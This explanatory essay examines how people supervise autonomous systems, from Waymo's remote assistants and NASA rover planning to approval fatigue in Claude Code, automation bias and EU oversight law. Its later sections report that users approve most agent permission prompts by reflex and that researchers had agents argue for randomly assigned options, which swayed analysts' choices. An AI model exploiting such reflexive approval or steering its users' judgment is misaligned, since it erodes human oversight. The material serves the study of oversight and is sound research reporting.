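A supervisor can watch every machine for signs of trouble or wait until one sends a request for help. Waymo's remote assistants wait for requests, so they have no continuous view of the drive and must understand each scene from scratch. Continuous watching keeps the supervisor informed, but it takes constant attention and tempts the supervisor to step in.

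For *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) had 24 participants at Coventry University monitor videos of automated vehicles in fleets of three, five, seven and nine, for 15 minutes per fleet size. The vehicles stopped repeatedly, usually for about 20 seconds. Participants had to identify the ones that were stuck and pass them to an imaginary second operator. They saw each vehicle's view ahead, a text message giving the reason for a stop, and a timer showing how long the vehicle had been stopped. A coloured border turned amber after ten seconds to show that the vehicle had detected the stop but predicted it would be temporary.

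In the last event for one vehicle in each session, the researchers left out the amber alert. Participants intervened significantly more often without it, both when the vehicle might need help and when it did not. The researchers had expected them to miss vehicles that needed help. Bogg and Birrell think people feel pressure to act when something remains unresolved, and that the alert relieves that pressure by suggesting that the vehicle is aware of its situation.

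A simpler explanation may be that participants thought the display was faulty. They had learned to expect the border to turn amber after ten seconds, and green meant that the vehicle was moving. When the border stayed green, it contradicted the timer, which showed that the vehicle was stationary. Calling for help is a sensible response to an apparent fault. The missing alert also always came in a final event, so tiredness or practice may have contributed.

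The longer the vehicle stopped, the more likely participants were to intervene (a correlation of 0.83). More than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, which participants could not see. One participant explained that, as time passed with no new information, a deliberate stop began to look like a malfunction. The missing information somewhat reduced this participant's trust in the vehicle, even though it was working correctly.

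Participants relied most on the vehicle's own message. They helped 92% of the time when the vehicle requested help and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not. This works well if the vehicle can detect when it is in trouble, but otherwise its message will mislead the person who is there to catch the mistake. The amber alert carried the same risk, since it also reduced interventions in the events designed to prompt one.

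Research on drones suggests that a person can sometimes supervise only very few machines. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, review studies in which people tracked targets better with two drones but struggled with three or more. In another study, operators with four vehicles were overloaded for most of the mission, even in undemanding conditions, and mission performance suffered most when they also had to communicate.

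A 2002 study found that performance was best when drones asked for consent before acting. Manual control did not reduce operators' workload, while fuller automation left them poorly informed when they needed to make a decision. Operators also neglected the drones when their other work was heaviest. A 2004 study found that a high workload can lead people to use automation even when they do not trust it much.

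In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues at NASA describe a ground station they built to let one person follow up to 30 airliners. The ground operator was not expected to watch them all closely. The station sorted alerts by whether they needed immediate action, could wait or were only advisory, and showed whether the operator or someone else had to respond. When an aircraft had to land elsewhere, a planning program ranked the possible airports. The operator chose one, agreed on it with the pilot and sent the route.

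The number of machines is a poor measure of a supervisor's workload unless one also knows how often they need attention and for how long. Thirty airliners, for example, are not ten times as hard to supervise as three drones. The airliners had pilots, and each 50-minute scenario called for only about six diversions, or roughly one for every four hours that an aircraft flew, while the drone operators had to keep tracking or directing their machines.

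Four airline dispatchers and two pilots tried the station. They were significantly more confident in the diversions they chose when they used a fuller version of the planner, which showed how it weighed fuel, weather and medical facilities and let them change the weights. On a nine-point scale, their agreement that they would rely on its recommendation without hesitation averaged only 5.7, but their agreement that they would rely on it for a very hard task with little time averaged 8.0. The sample is small, but the ratings fit the earlier result on workload. The participants expected to rely on the planner most when they had little time to check it, though they were still reluctant to let it decide for them.

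### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a remote assistant to confirm that its choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

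The assistants probably had a good view of each junction. An earlier description of the job by Waymo (2024) lists live video from the car's exterior cameras, a three-dimensional picture of what the car perceives, and the ability to rewind. The car and the assistant communicate mainly through questions and answers, so these tools don't help until an assistant opens the car's question. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. Some cars may therefore have had trouble reaching anyone.

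The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, says more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car by hand. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire. Nobody has published how many of the stalled cars were waiting for a confirmation, so the backlog may explain only some of the stalls.

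A rough calculation shows how easily such a backlog forms. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time. If 1,500 cars each sent one question at once and each answer took two minutes, 70 assistants would need about 43 minutes to answer them all. The two-minute figure is a guess, and staffing may have been different in December. Cars could also ask again at the next dark signal, which would prolong the backlog. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined at a March 2026 hearing to give the ratio of remote staff to vehicles.

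A robot can wait safely in its dock for an answer, but a car waiting at a junction blocks traffic, so here the lack of an answer was itself harmful. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that the cars also blocked one another. Clearing them might have required releasing particular cars first, and an assistant who answers each car separately may not see which answer would free the most other cars.

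Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Management and software both played a part, in that the software generated the requests and the company supplied the people to answer them. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars. It then responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark signals more decisively, which in effect moved some decisions from the assistants to the cars. It also told the March hearing that it had created a way to prioritise operational problems.

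Remote staff also cannot always move a car. Waymo told lawmakers that its assistants advise but do not drive, and that only a separate response team in the United States can move a stopped vehicle. After a shooting in Austin in 2026, a police officer got into a robotaxi and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

### A wrong answer about a school bus

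In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car received a wrong answer while it waited. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account, based partly on video, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Shortly before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. The Waymo car, empty and coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop.

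Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went past before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car and a car behind it then drove on while the stop arms were still out, and there was no crash.

The investigators have not said what the assistant could see. If the usual tools were working, the assistant had live video and could rewind it. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection delivered outdated images. That seems unlikely at Waymo's normal connection speeds, because the bus was still displaying its signals after the answer arrived. A frozen or badly delayed feed remains possible. The assistant may also have looked at the wrong thing, pressed the wrong button or taken the passing cars as a sign that the bus was not loading.

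The assistant answered a factual question from the car, but the answer in effect approved a plan to drive on. It is easier to give a wrong answer without the consequence in view, and an assistant who had to approve "pass this school bus" might have looked again. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

The case also reverses the usual worry about overtrust, since the machine's first action was right and the human's answer led it to break the law. Every company told Markey's office that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and Waymo wrote that its system can reject suggestions, but the system did not reject this one. A car that requests help because its confidence is low has little evidence for overruling the reply. It could still wait for a second opinion when a mistaken "No" could put children in danger, or remain stopped as long as it detects a stop arm.

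Waymo told regulators on 10 December 2025, a month before the Austin incident, that it would update the software of 3,067 vehicles because of earlier school bus incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the road safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. Chen (2026) says in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that the regulator is questioning whether the recall worked. Better software for recognising buses would reduce the number of questions vehicles send to remote assistants, but would not correct an assistant's wrong answer to those they still send.

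### Checking AI-planned drives on Mars

The engineers who run NASA's Perseverance rover cannot intervene during a drive, but they can spend time on the plan beforehand. Human planners normally set the waypoints, which are fixed locations that the rover drives between. For drives on 8 and 10 December 2025, the engineers had Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, set the waypoints and write the commands. The engineers then had to decide whether to send them.

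According to JPL, the rover team ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables to make sure the commands were compatible with its flight software. Anthropic says the simulation also projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards. The rover drivers then reviewed the route against images, including some the rover had taken from the ground.

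Those ground-level images showed sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly than the overhead images had, so the drivers divided the route more finely there. Anthropic says the model had not seen these images. JPL says the AI used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account unless JPL meant only the overhead images and terrain data. If Anthropic is right, the reviewers improved the plan using evidence the planner lacked. Someone checking the route against only the overhead images might have approved it unchanged.

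The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. Anthropic describes the engineers' corrections as minor and says they estimate the method would halve planning time. Anthropic has an interest in a good result, and neither organisation has published a list of the corrections or a comparison with routes people planned over the same ground. Two successful drives are only weak evidence of how often such plans fail.

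The rover's own navigation software makes the result harder to interpret because it can steer around obstacles between waypoints. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026), which uses data from about 500 Martian days of driving, attributes the rover's paths to both human planners' decisions and this software. A safe arrival may mean that the waypoints were good, or that the rover corrected for poor ones. To learn how far to trust the planner, the engineers would need to compare the planned path with the one the rover took and find out why they differed.

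Operators had time for the review because a parked rover is in little danger and only one plan was waiting. Long checks mean losing some science, but a rover that drives into soft sand may get stuck for good, as its predecessor Spirit did in 2009. During the power cut, Waymo's assistants had a data link thousands of times faster than the one to Mars, but too many cars were waiting for them.

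## Why attention fades when most plans are sound

The Perseverance engineers had one plan to check and plenty of time. A supervisor who receives plans all day, nearly all of them sound, may stop checking carefully even when there is time. Researchers describe four reasons for this: automation bias, complacency, habituation, and a tendency to miss rare targets. They can occur together, but each has a different cause.

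### Four ways to miss a faulty plan

Suppose the inspection robot plans to cross a deck where a maintenance crew will be working, and the supervisor on shore approves.

A supervisor with automation bias sees the crew's booking but still approves the plan, because the robot's planner has marked the route as clear. The supervisor can also err by omission, assuming that nothing is wrong because there is no warning. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, reports that automation bias causes both kinds of error and affects experts as well as beginners.

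The robot's routes have been fine for weeks and other work is waiting, so a complacent supervisor does not open the deck schedule and never sees the booking.

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps repeating. For example, a supervisor who has answered forty requests since breakfast might press "approve" on the next one before reading it. This can happen whatever the supervisor thinks of the robot. People who write about software agents often call the result "approval fatigue", a term that covers both habit and tiredness. The difference matters because a break should cure tiredness but may leave the habit intact. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats fatigue from repeated approvals as distinct from automation bias, and adds that the load grows with the number of agents.

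The supervisor may also read through the schedule and still overlook the booking, because hardly any of the schedules they have checked contained a conflict. This kind of mistake, a rare-target miss, can happen without a machine's recommendation. People also make it when they search luggage or X-rays.

### Complacency in a flight simulation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on complacency. Forty people each completed four 30-minute sessions of a PC flight simulation. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

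For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For the others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant-reliability group were substantially worse than the others at detecting the routine's failures. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant.

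The failures were visible to anyone who looked, but people stopped looking when they had other things to do. A shore supervisor who checks plans between other duties is therefore more likely to miss a failure than one who only checks plans. The experiment suggests that people check less once a machine's behaviour seems settled. It compared steady reliability with changing reliability, so it does not show that better automation causes more complacency.

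Complacency in this sense is a pattern of monitoring and may have little to do with attitude. In the 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite, people with more complacent attitudes towards automation caught more of its failures when its reliability stayed constant.

### Why people miss rare faults

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes Wolfe and colleagues' original finding on rare targets. Searchers missed 7% of targets when targets appeared on 50% of trials, and 30% when targets appeared on 1% of trials.

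The basketball-betting study left open whether people demand stronger evidence of a fault when faults become rarer. Later experiments indicate that they generally do. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports a consistent finding across studies that, when targets are rare, searchers miss more of them mainly because their criterion shifts. They can still tell targets from distractors about as well as before, but they become readier to answer "nothing there", so they usually raise fewer false alarms too.

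Under signal detection theory, supervisors should approve plans more readily when faults are rare, as in the earlier worked example, so a high miss rate does not prove carelessness. Approving more readily becomes dangerous if it goes too far for the harm a fault would do, or if faults become more common and the supervisor does not notice.

Feedback can strengthen the effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards and matching unfamiliar faces in which the effect appeared only when people learned whether their answers were right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Feedback is slow in remote work, which makes trust harder to calibrate but might weaken the effect, although nobody seems to have tested this with plans.

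People may instead miss rare targets because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among Ls on 1,420 screens. The T appeared on 10% of screens for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the screens, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of the T's rarity.

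If that is right, many misses are lapses in which the searcher barely weighed the evidence. The cause of the misses matters in a control room because changing what supervisors expect should shift their criterion, while shorter sessions or more varied work should do more to reduce mind wandering. The result depends on self-reports, and people who have just answered carelessly may infer that their minds were elsewhere. Dewis and colleagues withheld feedback on accuracy to keep participants from making that inference. Their rare targets were ten times as common as those in Wolfe's 1% condition.

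Professional experience does not remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff, and describes it as difficult to reduce.

### What Claude Code's users approve

The largest published figures on approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits a programmer's files and runs commands on the computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

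A high approval rate does not by itself show that users have stopped paying attention, since Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, users who refuse 3% would refuse about 30 commands for every dangerous one. Most refusals would then have some other reason, such as a harmless command that was not what the user wanted.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have used a mode that bypasses permission prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. The 97% approval rate therefore excludes many of the people who least want to be asked, as well as many routine commands that users have already given the agent standing permission to run. These exclusions make the high rate a little more worrying, but they don't show whether anyone read the prompts.

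The contrast with plans is consistent with habituation, since a user may see dozens or hundreds of prompts in a day and presumably far fewer plans. But plans differ from prompts in other ways. A plan usually arrives before much work has been done, when it is easy to change. It describes choices the user has opinions about, whereas a prompt may show one technical command that is hard to interpret. Users can reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, and this could account for much of the 39%.

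In these figures, people push back on plans more often than on prompts, but the figures don't measure whether people catch more faults in plans. Researchers could test that by planting the same dangerous step in both and varying how often each appears.

### The planted command

Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they knew as a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the purpose and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

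Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That decline looks like habituation or fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not say whether the command's position was random. If it was not, people who clicked quickly may have been more likely to see the command after 50 prompts, and their haste would explain part of the decline.

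Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the command, so repetition within the session can explain only a small part of the failure. The testers may have brought a habit of approving from other software, or may not have recognised the danger. Anthropic calls them professional testers, but "paid developers" in the caption to its chart, and the two groups might differ in how well they read commands.

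The low stakes may matter as much. The testers were not risking their own projects, and approving a plan without reading it can be rational when a mistake would do little harm. A developer whose own database was at risk would have more reason to read it. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual, and a developer absorbed in a real project may be in more of a hurry. It isn't clear whether real users would do better or worse.

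How often testers refused harmless commands is also unknown. Someone who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would stop 13.6% of dangerous ones without telling them apart from harmless ones. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of prompts overall. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, those who had already seen 50 prompts were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than an ordinary one.

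Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with automated checking, so it had an interest in finding that people perform poorly. An independent replication with developers working on their own code would be more convincing. Willison (2026), an outsider, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. However, he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

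If repeated prompts do wear out attention, asking for approval more often can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two hypothetical guards that decide when to consult a person. One prompts the person five times and gets careful answers. The other sends hundreds of prompts, and the person approves the malicious action by reflex when it comes up.

For a rough estimate based on the tester figures, suppose people stop 17% of the dangerous commands they are asked about when prompts are few, and 5% when prompts are many. Asking about a small selection of actions then stops more dangerous commands than asking about every action, as long as the selection includes more than 5/17, or about 29%, of the dangerous ones. Even if it included all of them, the person would still approve 83%.

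### Neglect or a change of method

Users also change how they supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

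Anthropic thinks experienced users no longer approve each step in advance, but instead watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. In the terms used for aircraft and robots, this is a move from approval by consent to approval by exception. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) likewise counts real-time monitoring, steering and auditing afterwards as oversight, so a user who stops answering prompts may still be overseeing the agent.

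Users' reasons for interrupting partly support this. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, users found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. The other published reasons were that users had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Correcting an agent requires some attention to what it is doing, but stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons listed.

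The rise in interruptions also has less flattering explanations. A user who approves every step can correct the agent by refusing a prompt, but one who has turned prompts off has to interrupt, so the same amount of correction would produce more interruptions. Turns without prompts may also cover more work, so there is more to interrupt in each one. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that part of the change may come from the product's default settings, which started new users on manual approval.

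Among Anthropic's own staff, however, human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. If the agent made fewer mistakes, fewer interventions may have been appropriate.

These figures don't measure how many faulty actions users caught. To find out, researchers would have to plant faults in the sessions of new and experienced users and count how many each group stopped in time.

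An agent can delete a folder faster than a person can read the command, so monitoring helps only with mistakes that someone can stop or undo. Most mistakes may be of that kind, since Claude classified only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions by agents on Anthropic's public API as irreversible. For the other actions, monitoring seems a reasonable replacement for approval. But a user who also lets the agent take irreversible actions without asking loses the only check that could come in time, unless something other than the user reviews those actions.

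### Whether oversight weakens the overseer

The central claim of *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) is that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who spend their days approving an agent's work get less practice at the work itself. These people lose track of what the agent is doing and become worse at judging it, so they are least prepared to step in when they are most needed. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

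They also cite a finding that experienced developers who oversee coding agents tend to assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. So even though reviewers reject plans at a high rate, someone who reads a plan carefully may then pay little attention to the actions that follow.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that poor oversight could also make the agents worse. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate a system. If tired people approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are harder to judge. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility, and it depends on developers using approvals without checking how carefully people reviewed the plans.

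They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while a long plan is under way. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The comparison with search engines looks weak, but Anthropic's usage figures show that people do adapt their supervision in some way. Nobody knows yet whether they catch more faults or fewer as a result.

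The evidence is stronger for a loss of attention than for a lasting loss of skill. The 1993 flight simulation supports the claim that attention fades within minutes, but people monitored well when they had no competing task, which suggests that this loss is reversible. Several of the studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite for a lasting loss of skill concern people who use AI to write or learn, and their skills may not decline in the same way as those of supervisors who review an agent's plans.

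The proposed remedies address different causes of missed faults. An agent could reduce habituation by finishing a logical unit of work and presenting all the changes together, so that the supervisor answers one request instead of twenty. Enforced breaks and rotation between tasks should help with fatigue. Supervisors could counter automation bias by recording their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.

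An employer could test whether supervisors are still paying attention by planting known faults in the agent's output, and order a break or retraining when a supervisor misses them. Planted faults may also help supervisors catch real faults they would otherwise miss because such faults are rare. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets in the long stretches that followed. But people who are more willing to report faults will also reject sound plans more often.

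Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking reading time as well. If people spend less and less time on each request while the approval rate stays the same, they may have stopped reading. Anthropic's August figures include approval rates but not reading times. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reading times is a form of workplace surveillance. Supervisors who know they are being timed can also leave a plan open without reading it.

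### What EU law asks about automation bias

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the systems' output, particularly when the systems provide information or recommendations for human decisions. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

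The duty on automation bias concerns awareness and does not set a share of faulty recommendations that overseers must catch. Awareness alone may achieve little, since *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. But the first paragraph of the legal article also requires a design that people can oversee effectively, including suitable interface tools. A regulator could use that broader duty against a system that sends its supervisor hundreds of indistinguishable requests, even though the article does not mention complacency, habituation or rare-target misses.

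The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, except in some policing, migration, border and asylum uses. Separate checks matter because automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and a second person who merely endorses the first one's answer adds little.

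Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, so a coding agent on an ordinary software project would probably fall outside it. Article 14 also does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

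## How the presentation of a plan shapes the judgment

Even an alert supervisor with time to read judges a plan mostly from what the machine presents. The machine recommends one option, gives reasons for it and leaves out others. A software agent often also writes the summary from which the supervisor learns how the work went. Any of these can influence the supervisor's judgment, even if every statement on the screen is true.

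### Options the supervisor never sees

Suppose the inspection robot can reach the north tower by two routes. The outdoor stairs take 20 minutes, with a 2% chance that the robot gets stuck. The indoor route takes 30 minutes, with a 0.5% chance. To compare them, the planner needs a figure for how much time a stuck robot costs. If its makers set that at five hours, or 300 minutes, the expected costs are

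outdoor: 20 + 0.02 × 300 = 26 minutes

indoor: 30 + 0.005 × 300 = 31.5 minutes

and the planner recommends the stairs. If they set it at a full day, the costs become 48.8 and 37.2 minutes, and it recommends the indoor route. The recommendation changes at about 11 hours.

A supervisor who sees only the outdoor route can compare the 20 minutes with earlier trips, accept the 2% as reasonable and approve. The information on the screen is correct, but it leaves out the five-hour figure that decided the choice of route. The supervisor, who knows that the technician who frees stuck robots visits the platform once a week, might have put that figure far higher. If the screen showed both routes and the five-hour figure, the supervisor could see that there was a choice and what it depended on.

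This kind of loss does not appear in the approval log. In the earlier threshold calculation, a sound plan was worth 10 and a refusal 0. If an unseen alternative was worth 14, the supervisor gives up 4 by approving the displayed plan, but the log shows only that the supervisor approved a sound plan and the robot completed it.

The dispatchers and pilots who tried NASA's diversion planner were more confident when they could see and adjust its weights, but it isn't clear whether seeing or adjusting them made the difference. Their confidence also doesn't show that the diversions were better. Someone who can adjust the weights may keep doing so until the planner recommends the airport they already had in mind, and the recommendation is then no evidence that the airport is a good choice.

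A proposal can also leave out what will happen after the supervisor approves it. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment were worst at catching conflicts that arose after they consented. A list of the automation's next steps, displayed before they consented, would have shown those conflicts, though a busy pilot might still have missed them.

### When reasons help

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory have tested whether supervisors judge a machine better when they can see the reasons for its actions. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, describe the model behind this work, which sorts the information a display can show into three levels. Level one covers the machine's current state, goals and plans. Level two adds the reasons for choosing one action over another, including the conditions that help or limit the machine. Level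 three adds predicted outcomes and their uncertainty. For the inspection robot, level one would be its position and route, level two the locked door that ruled out a shorter route, and level three its predicted remaining battery charge, with a margin of error.

Boyce and colleagues tested three levels of information on 45 college students, who monitored a small unmanned vehicle moving along a set path in a simulation. One group saw only the vehicle's current status. A second group also saw the areas that would help or hinder the vehicle, and a third saw all of this plus projections and uncertainty. The students answered questions about what the vehicle was doing and filled in trust questionnaires. The researchers expected each addition to improve understanding and raise trust, but also to require more mental work.

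Trust rose over the session only in the group that saw status and reasons. The groups did not differ significantly in workload or in how well they answered the questions. Boyce and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such displays could improve soldiers' trust and situation awareness (their grasp of what is going on around them). The results give some support for the claim about trust but none for the claim about awareness. The participants were students, and with about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement in understanding.

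The display raised the students' trust in the vehicle without a detectable rise in their understanding. That is not clearly a good result, because the vehicle itself was no more reliable. It is also unclear whether the fullest display failed, since learning how uncertain the vehicle's projections are gives someone a reason not to trust it more. The students never had to approve or refuse anything, so their ratings don't show whether the reasons would have helped them catch a bad plan.

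*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments that come closer to plan approval. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while also looking out for targets. When there might be trouble ahead, a software agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour, sometimes wrongly, and the participant accepted or rejected it. The researchers varied how much of the agent's reasoning its messages contained, at three levels, and used how often participants accepted wrong suggestions as a measure of complacency.

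In the first experiment, the map showed possible events on the convoy's current route but none on the suggested detour. Access to the agent's reasoning made people less complacent. But when the messages also included information that left the situation ambiguous, complacency returned, performance fell and trust matched the agent's reliability less well. In the second experiment, the map showed possible events on both routes. Access to the agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more.

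The results probably differed because reasons help most when they contain evidence the supervisor cannot get elsewhere. In the first experiment, the agent's reasons were the main clue to whether the detour was good. In the second, people could compare the routes on the map themselves. Wright and colleagues suggest that giving operators more information about their surroundings may offset some of the harm from poorly matched explanations. However, each experiment had different participants, so the contrast between the experiments is less reliable than the comparisons within each one.

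The harm from ambiguous information is the more useful warning for designers. Suppose the robot adds to its reasons that conditions on the stairs are "uncertain". The supervisor has to decide whether this is a reason to refuse, with nothing on the screen to help. Under time pressure, it is easiest to assume that the robot took the uncertainty into account. The supervisor is less likely to assume this if given a detail they can act on, such as when the stairs were last inspected. Designers can also state uncertainty as a number, which raises the separate question of whether the number is accurate.

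### Fifty analysts and an agent with a preference

The convoy's detours could turn out right or wrong, but Benk and Sokol point out that choices about priorities may have no right answer. Researchers can still measure how much a recommendation influences people's choices by assigning it at random.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a statistical analysis of data on a fictional farming cooperative's advisory programme and recommended what to do with the programme. The underlying paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes the participants as practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what causes what.

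Before making a final recommendation, each analyst had to make four choices about method, each with two defensible options. For every choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the analyst's agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. According to the news agency Mediafax, the researchers told the agents to argue for the assigned option without misrepresenting the data, and to change position if the evidence contradicted it.

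On average, analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. If the agent had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes the options, and Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the share for each choice.

| Choice | Options | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
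| Weighting of the data | Two defensible schemes | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Compare farms' levels after adjustment, or compare their changes over time | 82% |
| Farms to cover | All members of the cooperative, or only those in the programme | 81% |

Herdağdelen and colleagues also express the result as an effect of 72 percentage points. If 86% follow the agent whichever option it favours, 86% choose a given option when the agent favours it and 14% choose it when the agent favours the other, a difference of 72 points.

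Some analysts had already chosen an option before they heard the agent's argument. They switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. The agent's argument therefore changed minds rather than just breaking ties for the undecided, although some of those first opinions may have been loosely held.

### Whether the analysts were wrong to follow

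Both options were defensible, so 86% is not an error rate. An analyst who followed the agent on every choice could still produce a respectable analysis. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* makes the related point that following a convincing, methodologically sensible argument does not in itself mean giving up one's independence.

It may also have been reasonable given what the analysts knew. Suppose an analyst starts out undecided between options A and B and thinks the agent picks the better one 80% of the time. When the agent recommends A, the analyst should put the chance that A is better at 80%. In the experiment, the recommendation was chosen by coin flip and so carried no information about which option was better, but the analysts had no way to know that.

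An agent's argument for option A is evidence for A only if an equally good argument for option B would have been harder to make. In this study, the researchers had chosen options that each had a good case, but the analysts heard mainly one of the cases. Asking the agent for the best argument against its own recommendation might have shown them how evenly matched the options were. The same request would help a supervisor who suspects that a plan is only one of several good ones.

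The agent's preference had less effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it did not. In the main analysis, the effect was 17 points, which was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.069), even with a one-sided test, which makes significance easier to reach. By then the analysts had their own numbers, and the task had set a threshold of 3–4% for the productivity gain.

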